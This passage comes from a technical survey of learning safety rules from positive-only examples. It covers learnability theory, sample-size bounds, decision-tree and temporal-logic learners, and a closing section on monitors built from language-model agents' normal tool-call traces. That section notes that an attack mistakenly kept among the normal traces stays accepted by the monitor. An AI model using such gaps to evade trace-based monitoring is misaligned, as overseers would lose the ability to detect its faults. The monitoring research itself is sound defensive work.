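Tortoioli's figures are weak evidence that accuracy mattered. On each type of floor, the agent whose formula had the lowest F1 also had the smallest gain in safe episodes. If accuracy made no difference, this would happen on all three types only once in 27 times. But across all nine agents, the correlation between F1 and the gain is only about 0.34, and the largest gain, 23.6 points, came with one of the less accurate formulas.

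Some of the variation between agents was probably luck. The largest gain came on the layout where the first agent had done worst, with only 55.8% of its episodes safe, and an unusually bad agent will tend to look better after any retraining. This doesn't explain why the best first agents also improved, but it makes the size of individual gains hard to interpret. There were three layouts per type, with one first agent and one second agent compared on each. Training several agents on the same layout, with and without the penalty, would show how much the results vary by chance.

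The second agents also had hazard sensors and, throughout training, the simulator's cost signal. The experiment therefore tests whether the formula helps an agent that already has other information about danger. It doesn't test whether the formula could replace the cost signal, as it would have to if an engineer had only a log of safe trajectories.

Each second agent trained and ran on the layout that had produced its formula. The formula contains the coordinates of particular hazards, so if someone moved a hazard to the other side of the floor, the formula would still penalise the robot for crossing the hazard's old position, now safe, but not for entering its new one. The engineer would have to collect new safe trajectories and learn the formula again.

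## What positive examples alone cannot determine

Some places on a floor could be either safe or hazardous, and no log of safe positions, however long, would show which.

### Two floors with the same record

Two hypothetical 3 × 3 floors differ only in one corner, a square 0.5 units across. The corner is safe on floor A and a hazard on floor B. The robot follows the same policy on both floors and never enters the corner, perhaps because no goal appears near it.

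The recorded positions then have the same distribution on both floors, so any learner, even one that makes random choices, is as likely to return a given formula on A as on B. If the formula accepts a fraction a of the corner, it misses 0.25a square units of hazard on B and raises false alarms over 0.25(1 − a) square units on A. These two errors add up to 0.25, so the learner's average error is at least 0.125 on one of the floors. More positions from the same policy don't help, and neither do validation positions, because they and any score computed from them also have the same distribution on both floors.

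Breaking the tie requires an assumption from outside the data. INCAL+ relies on coverage, the assumption that the robot would have visited the corner if it were safe, so its formula should reject the corner. Someone who knows that the floor has exactly one hazard, and has already found it elsewhere, should accept the corner. Knowing the robot's goals could also help, because one could then check whether a shortcut through the corner would have helped the robot reach them.

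An engineer might reject the corner simply because misses are worse than false alarms. If a miss is 100 times as bad, rejecting is the better choice whenever the chance of a hazard is above 1 in 101. But the engineer can't estimate that chance from the log.

### Settling on a rule eventually

In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied a learner that receives an endless stream of positive examples and revises its guess after each one. The learner succeeds if its guess eventually becomes correct and never changes again. The examples can come in any order, but every positive example must eventually appear. This removes the problem of the unvisited corner, but Gold found that learners still fail on many classes of rules. In *Learning from Positive Data*, Muggleton notes that they fail even on regular grammars, which are among the simplest descriptions of sets of strings. According to Roy and colleagues, the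 result also covers the automata and temporal-logic formulas in their own work.

A similar argument works for floors. Suppose a floor has either no hazard or one rectangular hazard, which can be as small as we like, and all coordinates are fractions, so the positions can be listed. If a learner can identify the floor with no hazard, there must be some finite list of positions after which it guesses "no hazard" and no further positions would change the guess. Otherwise we could keep adding positions that change it and build a stream on which the learner never settles. But a small enough hazard can fit between the positions on any finite list. If the real floor has that hazard and the stream begins with the same list, the learner will guess "no hazard" forever.

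In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out exactly which classes of rules a learner can identify from positive examples alone. Each rule in the class must have a *tell-tale*, a finite set of its positive examples that no stricter rule in the class accepts in full, and a program must be able to list these sets. The rule "no hazard" has no tell-tale if hazards can be arbitrarily small.

It does have one if we know every hazard is at least 0.4 units wide and high, with sides parallel to the walls. On a 5 × 5 floor, a grid of 12 × 12 = 144 visited positions, about 0.385 units apart, leaves no room for such a hazard. The rule for a floor with one hazard needs only four positions, one in the middle of each edge, because any larger hazard containing that one would cover at least one of them. INCAL+ has no setting for minimum hazard size, but θ has a similar effect because boxes drawn from opposite sides can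 fill any gap narrower than 2θ.

Limiting the size of the rule helps with automata but not with floors. Only finitely many automata have, say, ten states or fewer, so a learner that always picks a strictest consistent automaton will eventually find the correct one if it is among them. But there are infinitely many formulas with one clause and four half-spaces, because the coefficients are real numbers.

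Muggleton instead uses a prior, which assigns a probability to each rule before any data arrive. He shows that grammars and logic programs can then be learned from positive examples with arbitrarily low expected error. This error is averaged over the rules that might be correct, so a learner can have a low expected error and still fail badly on a floor that the prior makes unlikely. In the two-floor example, the prior would have to include the probability that the corner is a hazard, and the robot's log could never correct that probability.

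### When a strictest consistent rule exists

Even when Gold's learner succeeds, nobody can tell from the data when its guess has become final. The *probably approximately correct* setting, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, requires a sample size fixed in advance. The learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a rule that misclassifies a new state with probability at most ε. The sample size may depend on ε and δ, but not on which rule is correct or how the states are distributed.

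Natarajan (1989), in *Some Results on Learning*, studied learners that see only positive examples and may reject some positives (false alarms) but must never accept a negative (a miss). He proved that a class of rules is learnable in this sense exactly when it meets two conditions. The number of rules must not grow too fast with the length of the examples, which in his work are strings of bits. The class must also be closed under intersection, meaning that if two rules overlap, the rule that accepts just their overlap also belongs to the class. The class then always contains a strictest rule that accepts all the examples seen, and the learner returns that rule.

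Boxes are a good example, because the overlap of two boxes is a box. Suppose the safe set is a box in d dimensions with sides parallel to the axes, and the learner returns the smallest box that contains n independent safe positions. We can work out how large n must be:

1. The learned box lies inside the true one, so there are no misses. All the errors are false alarms, in the margin between the two boxes.
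2. Along each of the 2d faces of the true box, mark off a strip just thick enough that a recorded position has probability ε/2d of falling in it.
3. If every strip contains a recorded position, the learned box reaches into every strip. The margin then lies entirely within the strips, whose total probability is at most ε.
4. All n positions miss a given strip with probability (1 − ε/2d)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nε/2d). The chance that they miss at least one of the strips is therefore at most 2d · e^(−nε/2d).
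5. This is no more than δ once n ≥ (2d/ε) ln(2d/δ).

For a flat floor with ε = δ = 0.05, this gives 80 × ln 80, or 351 positions. In six dimensions it gives 1,316, so the number of positions grows only a little faster than the number of dimensions.

Positions from one trajectory are not independent, but an engineer could take one random position from each episode. Tortoioli had roughly 280 to 385 violation-free episodes per agent, which is about enough to learn a box-shaped safe set on a flat floor, but a box cannot exclude hazards inside it.

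### Why a floor with holes is harder

If a floor has one rectangular hazard, the rule for it accepts everything outside a box. Suppose one such rule excludes a box on the left and another excludes a box on the right. The positions that both rules accept leave out both boxes, so no one-hazard rule describes them. There is usually no strictest rule that fits the data, because the hazard could be in any gap between the visited positions, and rules that put it in different gaps are neither stricter nor looser than each other.

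Natarajan's proof shows why a learner that is allowed no misses must fail in this case. Suppose all the examples come from the overlap of the two rules. Either rule could then be correct, so the rule the learner returns has to lie inside both. If the permitted error is small enough, the learner must return exactly the overlap, which the class doesn't contain.

Permitting some misses doesn't help, and neither does letting the learner return rules from outside the class. Suppose that a floor has 10,001 marked places, and that a tiny hazard covers one of them, chosen at random. Future states fall on the hazard half the time and are otherwise spread evenly over the 10,000 safe places. The learner sees 100 safe positions, so at least 9,901 places remain unvisited, and the hazard could be at any of them. If the learner accepts a share a of the unvisited places, its expected error is at least

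0.5a + 0.5 × 0.99(1 − a) ≥ 0.495

The first term is the chance of a miss, and the second is the chance of a false alarm. Every strategy is therefore wrong about half the time, and so is the formula "true". Recording thousands more positions would eventually help with this floor, but even that larger sample would be too small for a floor with more places and a smaller hazard.

The general theorem uses the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of points from which the rules in a class can pick out every possible subset. Any class with a finite VC dimension is learnable from examples with both labels, including the class of floors with one rectangular hazard, whose VC dimension is 4. Learning from positive examples alone requires more. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) restates a 1989 result by Gereb-Graus that, when the learner may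 return rules from outside the class, a class is learnable from positive examples exactly when the class of all finite intersections of its rules has a finite VC dimension. Intersecting floors with one hazard gives floors with any number of hazards. These can pick out any subset of any finite set of points by placing a tiny hazard on each point outside the subset, so their VC dimension is infinite and floors with one hazard are not learnable from positive examples alone.

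Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, credit Gereb-Graus, Shvaytser and Kivinen with completing the theory for this freer kind of learner, and describe the results as mostly negative, since even half-spaces in two dimensions are unlearnable. If the 10,001 places lie on a circle, a straight line can cut off any one of them, so the same argument applies. Even a formula with one clause and one half-space therefore cannot be learned from positive examples without further assumptions. The problem becomes easy if the direction of the line is known, as in x ≤ c with only c unknown, because the overlap of two such rules has the same form.

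Natarajan conjectured that closure under intersection would still be necessary if the learner were allowed misses but had to return a rule from the class. Ben-David and colleagues disproved this with a small example. The states are whole numbers, and the possible rules are {1}, {2} and every set {1, 2, i} with i at least 3. After the learner sees many 1s and 2s and nothing else, the natural choice is {1, 2}, which isn't in the class. The learner can instead return {1, 2, M}, with M chosen at random from a large range. This rule accepts at most one wrong number, and any particular number is very unlikely to be M.

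They found that this trick works whenever a class has a finite VC dimension and satisfies a condition they call *uniform exterior separability*. The condition requires that, for any small share η, there is a list of rules that all fit the data. If the data don't force a state to be safe, at most a share η of the rules on the list may accept it. The length of the list may depend on η but not on the data.

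Floors with one hazard also fail this condition. If position (1.5, 1) has been visited but (1, 1) and (2, 1) have not, any box that covers both unvisited positions also covers the visited one. Every rule that fits the data therefore accepts at least one of the two unvisited positions, so in any list of such rules, at least half accept the same one.

Ben-David and colleagues also found a class that a deterministic learner can learn only if it sometimes returns a rule that rejects a positive example it has seen. The original INCAL+ never returns such a rule, because it requires its rule to fit every visited position.

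### What an even spread of visits adds

These impossibility results allow the states to have any distribution, including one that puts half its probability on a tiny hazard. *PAC Learning from Positive Statistical Queries* (Denis, 1998) shows that learning from positive data becomes possible only when the learner has extra information about the distribution. For a robot, it is natural to assume that recorded positions are spread over the whole safe set and to measure errors by area.

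Learning where a distribution can produce points is called *support estimation*. In 1980, Luc Devroye and Gary Wise studied an estimator much like the box union Bθ, with balls in place of boxes. It converges to the support if the radius shrinks to zero slowly enough that the expected number of samples in a ball keeps growing. Convergence can still be extremely slow if the robot rarely visits some places. To calculate a sample size, we need the density of visits to be *bounded away from zero*, meaning that every part of the safe set gets at least some positive minimum rate of visits per unit of area.

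Under this assumption, counting cells gives a bound on how many recorded positions are enough. Divide the example floor, with its hazard in the middle square, into cells of side θ whose edges line up with the hazard's. If a cell contains a visited position, the box around that position covers the whole cell, because it extends θ in every direction. Once every safe cell contains a visited position, Bθ covers the whole safe set and extends at most θ into the hazard from each side. Suppose there are N safe cells, and each recorded position falls in any given one with probability at least p. Then the probability that n independent positions miss at least one safe cell is at most N · e^(−pn), which is no more than δ once n ≥ (1/p) ln(N/δ).

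The table applies this formula to a robot that visits the safe floor evenly, with δ = 0.05. The last column gives the largest area of the hazard that the boxes could cover, out of one square unit.

| θ | Safe cells | Positions that suffice | Hazard covered, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 128 | 1,005 | 0.75 |
| 0.125 | 512 | 4,728 | 0.44 |
| 0.05 | 3,200 | 35,414 | 0.19 |

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. In d dimensions, θ and the depth to which the boxes reach into a hazard can both shrink roughly in proportion to ((ln n)/n)^(1/d). Halving that depth on a flat floor takes a little more than four times as much data. If the robot visits part of the floor at a tenth of the average rate, the requirement in the first row rises from 1,005 positions to about 10,000. If it never visits a safe corner, p is zero and no number of positions suffices. The box union then converges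 to the support, which leaves the corner out.

We can use the same reasoning to judge when a gap in the data is evidence of a hazard. On Tortoioli's 5 × 5 floor, one hazard takes up 0.64% of the area. If the robot covered that floor evenly, the chance that 1,500 positions would all miss a given safe patch of this size would be 0.9936^1500, or about 1 in 15,000. In a part of the floor that the robot visits a tenth as often, the chance is 38%. A gap the size of a hazard is therefore strong evidence where the robot goes often and almost no evidence where it rarely goes. INCAL+ uses the same θ everywhere, so it can't account for this difference. Choosing θ separately for each small area, as Tortoioli did in her later runs, partly corrects for this.

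Morettin and colleagues do not give a convergence rate for the box union or a test for whether any θ makes it fit the true support closely. Their algorithm accepts background knowledge, which they use to rule out impossible combinations of true/false values. An engineer who knew that an unvisited corner was safe could also use this to stop INCAL+ from labelling points there as unsafe, but the solver might still return a formula that rejects the corner.

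### The cost of more coordinates

Tortoioli's states had two coordinates. A formula that accounted for stopping distance would also need speed, and a drone's position and velocity alone require six numbers.

Suppose the safe set is a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and θ is 0.05. The box around each visited position is 0.1 across and fills 0.1ᵈ of the cube, so covering the cube takes at least 10ᵈ boxes. That is 100 positions in two dimensions and a million in six, even if the robot places them perfectly. For random positions, the formula for counting cells gives about 3,600 in two dimensions and 1.3 billion in six. Tortoioli stored 100,000 positions per agent, and in six dimensions their boxes could cover no more than a tenth of the cube.

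The smallest enclosing box needs only 1,316 examples in six dimensions because it accepts the space between the visited positions, however far apart they are. INCAL+ also learns a formula with few parameters, but that formula must reject any safe state farther than θ from every visited one, however simple the true boundary is, so INCAL+ can't get by with few examples in the same way.

Larger boxes would cover the space with less data but could also cover hazards. Covering the six-dimensional cube with 1,000 positions would require boxes at least 0.316 units across. Boxes of that size around positions on opposite sides of a hazard 0.3 units wide could cover it completely.

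A robot's real trajectories fill a six-dimensional cube unevenly. A trained drone probably flies at similar speeds along similar routes, so its states cluster together and far fewer boxes would cover them. The formula would then describe how the drone usually flies, and it would reject a safe route flown at an unusual speed.

### Adding positions without labels

Much of the recent theory also gives the learner *unlabelled examples*, which are states not marked as safe or unsafe. On a floor, these could be random points. Tortoioli already generated such points, but she used θ to decide which to label unsafe.

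A learner can use unlabelled points without θ. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2026) restates a 2002 theorem by Liu and colleagues. Among the rules in the class that accept all the positive examples, the learner picks the one that accepts the fewest unlabelled points. For a class of VC dimension d, it needs (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε examples of each kind, up to a constant factor.

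On the 3 × 3 floor, the correct rule accepts eight ninths of the area, or about 89% of the random points. The learner's choice accepts no more than that, because the learner could also have chosen the correct rule. If there are enough positive examples to keep false alarms to at most 1% of the floor, the learner's choice must correctly accept at least about 88% of the floor as safe. Ignoring sampling error, misses can then cover at most 1% of the floor.

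The theorem assumes that positive examples follow the same distribution as unlabelled ones, except that they leave out the unsafe states. If the unlabelled points cover the whole floor evenly, the robot must cover the safe floor evenly too. Suppose the real hazard is in the unvisited corner of floor B, and the rule allows only one hazard of that size. The learner will find it, because excluding that corner removes the most unlabelled points. On floor A, the learner will exclude the same corner and be wrong. The unlabelled points let the learner choose between the two floors only because of the theorem's coverage assumption.

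*Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2025) proves that more positive examples can't always make up for a shortage of unlabelled ones. In the setting it studies, the number of unlabelled examples must grow in proportion to 1/ε², however many positive examples there are. This setting is probably harder than Liu's, one where no rule fits perfectly, since the result would otherwise contradict Liu's theorem.

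Lee and colleagues relaxed the requirement that the unlabelled data come from exactly the right distribution. Let D* be the distribution of the states on which the rule will be judged, and D the *reference distribution* that produces the unlabelled points. They require that, for every region S,

D*(S) ≤ (1/σ) · D(S)^(1/q)

for some known σ between 0 and 1 and some known q of at least 1. Any region that matters under D* must therefore also receive some reference points. For example, if half the reference points come from D* and the other half are junk, the condition holds with σ = 1/2 and q = 1.

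Under this condition, every class with a finite VC dimension becomes learnable, including half-spaces and floors with one hazard. The number of samples needed, apart from constants and logarithms, is

(VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / (εσ)^(2q)

When q = 1, halving the permitted error takes four times as many samples. When q = 2, it takes 16 times as many.

Picking the rule that accepts the fewest unlabelled reference points can fail when the reference distribution is imperfect. Suppose the robot never uses a 2 × 2 storage room beside the floor, but the reference points cover it too. Excluding the room removes 4 of every 13 reference points, while excluding the real hazard removes only 1 of 13. If the rule can exclude just one box, the learner will exclude the storage room and miss the hazard.

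Lee and colleagues address this by repeating the selection about 1/ε times. Each round concentrates on the region where the previous round may have gone wrong, and the final rule accepts only what every round accepted. On this floor, the first round would exclude the storage room and a later round would exclude the hazard. The final rule would then exclude two regions, so it would no longer belong to the class of rules with one hazard. Lee and colleagues show that no learner restricted to that class can succeed under their assumptions.

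This procedure would suit the formulas that INCAL+ learns, since joining the results of several rounds with "and" gives another formula in conjunctive normal form. An SMT solver might handle each round, but finding the rule that accepts the fewest points is an optimisation problem and is usually slower than finding any rule that fits. Later rounds would probably also reject some safe floor, adding clauses to the formula that correspond to no real hazard.

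For the two floors, the answer depends on what D* describes. If it describes where the first robot goes, the corner has probability zero, so calling it safe or unsafe doesn't count as an error. If it describes a second robot that does enter the corner, the positive examples must include the corner whenever it is safe, and the first robot's log doesn't include it. So the theory doesn't cover learning a formula from one agent's positions and using it to guide another agent with different habits, as Tortoioli did.

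Tortoioli could have used her discarded episodes as unlabelled data, since the same policy produced them and they included visits to hazards. The episodes she kept would still not have met the theorem's requirement that positive examples leave out only unsafe states, because her filter probably also left fewer examples of safe positions near hazards.

Running time is a separate difficulty. Lee and colleagues give a faster method for rules that polynomials can approximate well, but its running time generally grows exponentially as ε shrinks, and they cite a lower bound showing that no algorithm in a broad family can avoid this. *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026) studies the case where the reference points have a Gaussian distribution and the rule depends on only a few weighted sums of the coordinates, as formulas with few half-spaces do. The paper identifies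 a single exponent that governs both how fast an algorithm can run and how hard the problem is. Random points on a bounded floor are not Gaussian, so these running times don't carry over directly to the robot.

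## Other learners of readable rules from positive examples

INCAL+ chooses the boundary by keeping the formula small and rejecting everything farther than θ from a visited position. Several other algorithms also learn readable rules from positive examples, but they use different criteria to choose among the rules that fit the examples.

### Boxes around an expert's states

Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, start with the states an expert visited. They build a *decision tree*, which divides the data using one variable at a time. An ordinary decision tree picks the divisions that best separate positive from negative examples. A *one-class* tree has no negatives, so it looks at where the positives cluster:

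1. For each variable, estimate how densely the expert's states lie along it, by placing a smooth bump on every state and adding up the bumps.
2. Use the peaks of this density to divide the variable's range into intervals.
3. Score how well the intervals divide the data, and split on the variable with the best score.
4. Repeat inside each interval.

The result is a set of boxes, and everything outside them counts as unsafe. Because the boxes are bounded, the algorithm cannot return the formula "true", which would count every state as safe. Smoothing the density and limiting the tree's depth stop the algorithm from listing the states one by one.

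In their example, an agent crosses a square floor from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.9), and the tree encloses three expert trajectories in two boxes. One box covers x from 0.1 to 0.7 and y from 0.1 to 0.3. The other covers x from 0.7 to 0.9 and y from 0.1 to 0.9. The extracted formula describes the unsafe states, so it is true where an INCAL+ formula would be false:

x < 0.1 ∨ x > 0.9
∨ (0.1 < x < 0.7 ∧ y < 0.1) ∨ (0.1 < x < 0.7 ∧ y > 0.3)
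∨ (0.7 < x < 0.9 ∧ y < 0.1) ∨ (0.7 < x < 0.9 ∧ y > 0.9)

Baert and colleagues claim that a union of boxes is convex, meaning that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. Their own example disproves this, because its boxes contain (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8) but not the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5). They use convexity to argue that a policy is safe if its average features lie in the safe set, so that argument fails. Their experiments are unaffected because the program checks each state separately. A convex safe set also couldn't include the floor on all sides of a hazard without including the hazard itself.

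To shorten the formula, they train a new agent that pays a cost of 1 whenever the formula is true. During training, the program counts how often it checks each alternative in the formula and how often the agent violates it. It then deletes the alternatives with a low ratio of violations to checks (below 0.001 in their published formulas). The reasoning is that an agent seeking reward mostly breaks a rule when breaking it pays. If the expert passed up that reward, the rule probably reflects a real constraint. In the example, only one alternative survives:

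0.1 < x < 0.7 ∧ y > 0.3

This rule has no upper limit on y. If the hazard stops short of the top wall, the rule also forbids a safe route around the other side, which no expert took.

Pruning uses the reward, so the shortened formula depends on the new agent's goal as well as the positive examples. If that agent has no reason to approach a particular hazard, the program may delete the rule that guards against it, and an agent with a different goal could then drive into the hazard.

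### What the trees learned from robots and drivers

Baert and colleagues tested the trees in Safety Gym, the simulator Tortoioli used, but instead described the robot's state by its velocity, its acceleration and 16 sensor readings that rise from 0 to 1 as a hazard gets closer in each direction. One fragment of the learned formula classifies a state as unsafe if sensor 0 reads at most 0.22 and sensor 1 reads more than 0.81. Such a rule contains no map coordinates, so it still applies when the hazards are in different places. However, the formula for the Point robot's Goal task is long, with 18 alternatives even after pruning.

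The sensor readings probably also made the problem easier for a tree. On a map, a hazard lies in the middle of each coordinate's range. If a robot covers the 3 × 3 example floor evenly, the density of its x values falls by only a third across the hazard, because the robot still visits the floor above and below it. For one of Tortoioli's 0.4-unit hazards on a 5 × 5 floor, the density falls by 8%, which smoothing could easily hide. With a proximity sensor, the dangerous readings are the highest ones, so a single upper limit can exclude them.

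Agents trained with the learned formulas came close to the experts' reward and cost, averaged over ten trials. The experts were themselves trained agents that sometimes entered hazards, so their data were not purely positive. Baert and colleagues also reused formulas across robots and tasks. The table shows the Point robot's results on the Goal task with formulas from four sources. In the Push task, the robot must push a box to the goal.

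| Source of the formula | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, Goal task | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Car robot, Goal task | 12.2 | 41.0 |
| Point robot, Push task | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Car robot, Push task | 0.1 | 13.9 |

On the Goal task, the formulas from the Push task kept the cost low, but the robot earned almost no reward. Using the Point robot's Goal formula for the Push task raised the cost from 26.2 to 54.5. Both tasks require the robot to avoid hazards, yet the learned boundary depended heavily on what the demonstrator was trying to do.

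Tree depth also matters, because deeper trees give stricter formulas. Baert and colleagues used the depth that gave the best results in each environment. They appear to have judged those results partly by the true cost, which an engineer with only expert data would not have.

Baert and colleagues also learned rules from recordings of real vehicles on German motorways. Some of these rules are sensible, such as minimum distances to the road edges and to the car in front, while others describe drivers' habits. The formula treats any speed below 20.67 metres per second (about 74 km/h) as unsafe, so every car in a traffic jam would violate it. Another rule forbids staying in the right-hand lane when the lane to the left is clear for more than about 330 metres in both directions. The researchers call this rule debatable, and German law requires drivers to keep right. Even so, agents trained with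 the formula left the road less often and had fewer collisions than agents trained with a hand-designed penalty for both.

### Negatives from an agent that ignores the constraint

In *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, a workshop paper from the same year, Baert, Leroux and Simoens generate unsafe examples and then learn a rule from both safe and unsafe examples. They choose the unsafe examples by working out where an agent would have gone if nothing had been off limits, whereas INCAL+ chooses them by distance.

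It uses a *variational autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses each input into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on the expert's states, the network should reconstruct similar states well and unfamiliar ones badly. The researchers then train a second agent in a simulator with the same goal but no constraints. If this agent visits a state that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, the method treats that state as probably unsafe, because it was useful for reaching the goal and yet the expert stayed away from it.

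Another neural network learns the rule from these labels. One layer contains up to 10 linear inequalities, the next joins them into 25 "and" groups, and the last joins those groups with "or". After training, a person can read the formula off the network. The trivial formula "true" no longer fits because the labels now include negatives.

In the one experiment, an agent had to travel from the bottom left of a floor to the top right, and a region on the direct route was off limits. The learned rule for forbidden states was x < 10.9 ∧ y > 7.6. Its *intersection over union* with the true region was 0.86, meaning that the area the two regions shared was 86% of the area that either covered. Baert and colleagues then replaced some of the expert trajectories with ones that ignored the constraint:

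| Share of trajectories ignoring the constraint | Learned rule for forbidden states | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | x < 10.9 ∧ y > 7.6 | 0.86 |
| 10% | x < 11 ∧ y > 6.2 | 0.81 |
| 20% | x < 10 ∧ y > 4.4 | 0.67 |
| 30% | x < 10 ∧ y > 13.8 | 0.40 |

They conclude that the method tolerates violations in up to 20% of trajectories. That limit seems generous, because at 20% the errors already cover a third of the combined area. At 30%, the rule accepts most of the forbidden region.

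The generated negatives can be wrong even when every expert obeys the constraint. Suppose two equally short routes lead around a table, and the expert always goes left. If the unconstrained agent happens to go right, the method will label the right-hand route unsafe, even though the expert had no safety reason to avoid it.

The method can also fail to produce negatives where it needs them. A hazard gets no labelled points if it lies off the unconstrained agent's route or if the autoencoder reconstructs it well, which could happen if the expert often passed on both sides of it. In the experiment, neither agent had any reason to visit the far upper-left corner, so the rule's classification there is extrapolation. It was correct because the true region had roughly the same simple shape as the rule.

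### Rules about order

All the formulas so far classify one state at a time, but some safety requirements concern the order of events. For example, a robot that moves between a corridor (C), a wash station (W) and a laboratory (L) may have to wash before it enters the laboratory. The trace C W C L is then safe, while C L C W is not. Both traces contain the same places, so any state formula that accepts every state in the first also accepts every state in the second.

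*Linear temporal logic* can express the requirement as

¬L U W

where U means "until". The robot must stay out of the laboratory until it reaches the wash station. The first trace satisfies this because W comes before L, and the second does not. An engineer could make the rule visible to INCAL+ by adding a true/false variable, "washed", to each state, but would first have to know that washing mattered.

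Roy and colleagues learn both temporal formulas and *automata*. An automaton reads a trace one symbol at a time, moving between a fixed number of internal states, and accepts the trace if it finishes in an accepting state. The algorithm starts with the automaton that accepts everything, then uses a solver to find one that stays within the user's limit on internal states, accepts all the recorded traces, and accepts strictly fewer other traces. It repeats this step until the solver proves that no such automaton exists.

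The size limit strongly affects the answer. Suppose the robot's record contains C W L, C W C L and C W L L. With a limit of two internal states, "the trace ends in L" is a valid answer, because no two-state automaton accepts these traces and strictly fewer others. But this rule also accepts C L, in which the robot never washes.

With three internal states, a valid answer is an automaton that lets the robot stay in the corridor, requires it to wash exactly once, and then lets it move freely between the corridor and the laboratory. The three states are "not yet washed", "washed" and a dead end for traces that have broken the rule. This automaton correctly rejects C L, but it also rejects C W W L, in which the robot washes twice. There can be several strictest automata of the same size, none stricter than another, and the algorithm returns only one.

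Roy and colleagues compared their algorithm with the earlier one by Avellaneda and Petrenko on 28 random automata, using 1,000 positive traces for each. The new algorithm needed about a seventh as many rounds but took about the same total time, because each round was harder to solve.

For temporal formulas, they generated 10,000 positive traces from each of 12 known rules. Their faster method returned a formula at least as strict as the true rule in only five cases. In the other seven, the learned formula accepted some traces that the true rule forbids. Two of the rules exceeded the size limit of ten, so the method could not have recovered them exactly. To save time, they also compared formulas only on traces of up to eight steps. For formulas of this size, a full guarantee of strictness would have required considering traces of up to 2²⁰⁴⁸ steps.

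They also learned rules from a simulated drone's flights. One rule is that the drone either always glides or never does, and another is that it rolls whenever it turns. Both are readable and fit the data, but neither is obviously a safety rule, and the experiment did not test them on unsafe flights.

### Fitting numerical limits tightly

*Signal temporal logic* adds numbers and time windows to such rules. *TeLEx* (Jha, Tiwari and colleagues) takes a rule with blanks, called a *template*, and fills in the blanks from positive traces. Under one template, a car's speed must fall to α or below within six seconds whenever its steering angle is at least 0.2. In the example trace, the car starts to turn at two seconds and its speed falls to 8 by eight seconds, so any α of 8 or more fits.

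The standard measure of how well a trace satisfies such a rule is its *robustness*, the margin by which the condition holds. Here the margin is r = α − 8, so choosing the most robust rule would favour an absurd limit such as 1,000. Jha and colleagues instead maximise a *tightness* score,

1 / (r + e^(−βr)) − e^(−r)

where β controls how sharply the score peaks. The table gives its value for β = 10, leaving out a constant factor for the length of the time window.

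| α | Margin r | Tightness |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | −0.1 | −0.72 |
| 8.2 | 0.2 | 2.16 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 992 | 0.001 |

The score is negative when the trace breaks the rule, highest when the limit is just above 8, and close to zero when the limit is very loose. A larger β moves the peak closer to 8. The score is also smooth, so an optimiser can follow its slope. This made the search 30 to 100 times faster than with methods that don't use slopes.

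Jha and colleagues applied the method to a 221-second recording of driving released by Udacity. For steering angles beyond 0.2 in either direction, it learned that the speed must be at most 22.01. This limit is essentially the highest speed in the recording during such turns. A driver who turns slightly faster will break the rule, but the recording doesn't show whether 22.01 is a safe speed.

The template determines what kind of boundary the method can find. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (2026) applied TeLEx to 20 trajectories around an obstacle in a corridor, ten on each side. The templates described boxes, and one version used different boxes for two parts of the journey. Any box that contains trajectories on both sides of an obstacle also contains whatever lies between them. Excluding the obstacle would require a template with an "or", such as "left of a or right of b", which someone would have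 to think to include. A later version of the method, *TeLEx* (2019), builds the formula's structure automatically from simpler parts.

### Rules from the normal traces of software agents

Since 2025, researchers have applied similar ideas to language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as a file search or a database query. Each trace is a sequence of tool calls, and the rules describe which sequences are normal.

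In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) use the example of an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. The agent looks up the patient's symptoms, analyses the description, and then calls a tool for each relevant department. Their program uses normal traces to arrange the tools into levels. If some traces call orthopaedics before psychiatry and others do the reverse, the program treats the two as interchangeable. It can therefore accept orders it has not seen, but still reject a trace that chooses a department before looking up the symptoms.

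The program also summarises the conditions under which normal traces use each short sequence of tools. This second check is meant to catch calls that come in a normal order but don't fit the situation, such as sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a healthcare agent and a corporate purchasing agent, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each. The F1 scores were high, at 0.93 and 0.96, but the abnormal traces had the same two faults the program checks for: they either broke the usual order or were inconsistent in meaning. The program also flagged attacks by a company's internal security testers, which is better evidence that it can catch faults its designers didn't construct themselves.

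The method is sensitive to bad training data because it lets new traces add relations between tools but never remove them. If an attack is mistakenly included among the normal traces, the method may keep accepting the order of calls it used, however many clean traces follow.

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, build a much simpler automaton. It has one internal state for each type of action, plus a starting state. It allows one action to follow another if the record contains that pair, though they drop most pairs that occur only once. From the trace "user, search, edit, search, execute", for example, the automaton learns that both editing and executing can follow a search. It would accept "user, search, execute", but not "user, edit".

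Across 12 datasets, these automata had 7 to 43 internal states, and the program built each in about a tenth of a second or less. On the eight datasets of real traces with labelled outcomes, they followed at least 99.7% of the steps in new traces, on average, and rejected at least 99.9% of traces whose steps had been shuffled.

However, how well a trace fitted the automaton barely predicted whether the agent had succeeded. The researchers measured this with *AUROC*, the chance that a score ranks a random failure as more suspicious than a random success. Fit alone scored about 0.50, the same as guessing. This is partly because they built the automata from both failed and successful runs, so the sequences in the failures also counted as normal. The result still shows that a model can describe an agent's usual behaviour very accurately without separating good runs from bad.

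Remembering only the last action also limits which rules the automaton can represent. If the washing robot's record contains C W C L often enough, the automaton learns that L may follow C. It then accepts C L, because it does not store whether the robot washed before returning to the corridor.

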